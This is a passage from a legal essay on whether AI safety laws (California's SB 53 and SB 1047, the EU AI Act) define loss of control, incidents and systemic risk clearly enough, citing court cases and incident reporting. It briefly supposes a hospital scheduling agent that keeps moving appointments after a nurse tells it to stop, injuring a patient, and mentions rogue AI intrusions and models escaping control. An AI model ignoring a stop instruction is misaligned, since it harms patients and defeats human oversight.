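The casualty and property thresholds also help, because a developer has to classify only the disobedient acts that could foreseeably lead to a very large disaster. They don't help with incident reports, because a loss of control is reportable if it injures one person. If a hospital's scheduling agent kept moving appointments after a nurse told it to stop, and a patient was injured by missing treatment, this might be a loss of control or just a faulty product. If California sought a penalty because the developer hadn't reported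 it, a court could find that the developer had no fair warning in that case and leave the clause in force.

A developer might argue that the stricter test applies because SB 53 regulates speech by requiring reports and banning misleading statements. That argument has some merit, but the ban is easier to defend because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Legal certainty in the EU

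The EU's nearest equivalent is the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping groups challenged an EU directive that required penalties for pollution caused by "serious negligence". The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive because negligence was already a familiar idea in the member states' legal systems. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), holding that people must be able to foresee a law's consequences to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary.

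The AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk have a "significant impact on the Union market" is harder to defend than "serious negligence", because lawyers have no comparable body of cases on when an AI model's impact becomes significant. But the Code of Practice names four risks, so a provider could hardly claim surprise if the Commission fined it for ignoring one of them, such as cyberattacks.

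The position would be different if the Commission fined a provider for failing to assess a risk, such as mass unemployment, that neither the Code nor any official guidance had mentioned. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, so a provider that size would have strong reason to argue that the law gave no adequate warning. The act reduces the problem by allowing such fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. A court would probably uphold the definition but might cancel the fine.

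### What developers have to get right

The best reply to the objection is that the state laws mostly require developers to describe what they do about catastrophic risk. If a company's framework promises to test every new model's ability to help with nerve agents, anyone with access to the company's records can check whether it ran the tests, even if nobody knows the true probability of an attack.

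A developer can also be wrong about that probability without breaking the law. Suppose it publishes an estimate of one in a million, explains its method, and later learns of evidence that the risk was a hundred times higher. The ban on misleading statements doesn't apply if the original statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An honest estimate that ignored obvious evidence would still be covered by the ban, because the statement must meet both conditions.

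This exemption doesn't cover incident reports, so a developer that honestly but wrongly decides that an event isn't a critical safety incident can still face a penalty. The dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion shows that it can be unclear whether an event qualifies.

In California, a developer that is unsure whether a definition applies can simply file a report. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, and the developer can amend one as it learns more. Vague wording is therefore much less of a burden than it would have been under SB 1047, where a developer in doubt might have had to hold back a product worth billions of dollars. If every developer reported when in doubt, however, the state could receive more reports than its staff could read.

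Anthropic says in its letter in the California Legislature's September analysis that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already follow. This is some evidence that companies can comply, although a company has an interest in supporting rules it already meets.

Supporters can also point out that people have long had to judge what is reasonable without exact figures. A surgeon or a dam builder can owe damages for taking an unreasonable risk even if no statute specifies how much risk is too much. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law and remarked that people's fate often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree.

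The comparison with tort law is imperfect because surgeons can learn from thousands of past cases and frontier developers can't. Voluntary standards and other companies' frameworks give developers some guidance, but those are only a few years old. This limited guidance is a good reason to be lenient in early cases, but a weaker reason to have no law, because courts develop legal standards by deciding cases.

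SB 1047 partly addressed this problem. Its general duty was one of reasonable care, but it required each developer to write its own safety requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 also relies on companies' own documents but has no equivalent requirement. In July 2025, the Chamber of Commerce coalition argued that the draft's disclosure rules were "far too specific", while also calling its definitions vague. The enacted law defines harm more tightly but leaves companies more freedom to make vague promises.

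### The price of precision

Making every term precise would create other problems. An exact training threshold misses any dangerous model just below it, and lists can become outdated. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks SB 53 should have covered the OpenAI intrusion. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law too.

The Chamber of Commerce coalition has objected to both vague and exact terms. In 2024 it predicted that SB 1047's training threshold, one of the bill's most exact terms, would be "obsolete within a year". More than two years later, all three state laws use the same figure of 10^26 operations, though that doesn't show that it measures danger well. The coalition preferred to focus on the risks of individual models. That approach would cover small but dangerous models, but someone would have to decide how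 much risk is enough, which would bring back the uncertainty the coalition disliked in the definitions.

The law should be precise about who it covers, because a company needs to know that before it spends money on training. Descriptions of dangerous behavior need more general language, since nobody can list every way a model might escape control. A regulator could make that language easier to apply by publishing official examples, for instance ten short cases, including the hospital scheduling agent, and stating which ones a developer must report.

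### Courts, guidance and incident counts

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order emphasizes conflicts with federal rules and interference with interstate commerce, but it also allows challenges to laws that are "otherwise unlawful", so the task force could argue that a law is too vague. A company could raise vagueness as a defense if California tried to fine it. That defense would probably have a better chance than a lawsuit against the whole definition, because the court could consider one doubtful event instead of every possible use of the law.

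California's public reporting page does not explain what counts as a loss of control or a "materially increased" risk. The page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* from the Office of Emergency Services, quotes the duty to send summaries of internal risk assessments and links to a portal for those summaries and incident reports. Ziosi and her coauthors think California still has to settle how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect its early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

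The first official figures on incidents are due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly reports. CalMatters notes that these will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved. They could still show how developers interpret the law. If the office received 200 reports and only three met the definition, developers would probably be reporting out of caution. A total of zero could mean either that nothing serious had happened or that companies were reading the definition narrowly.

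California may soon require more of developers. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed. On November 18, his office announced the next steps toward "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards require companies to prevent catastrophic risks as well as describe them, misjudging what the definition covers will have much worse consequences for developers, and they will have a stronger case for precise wording.
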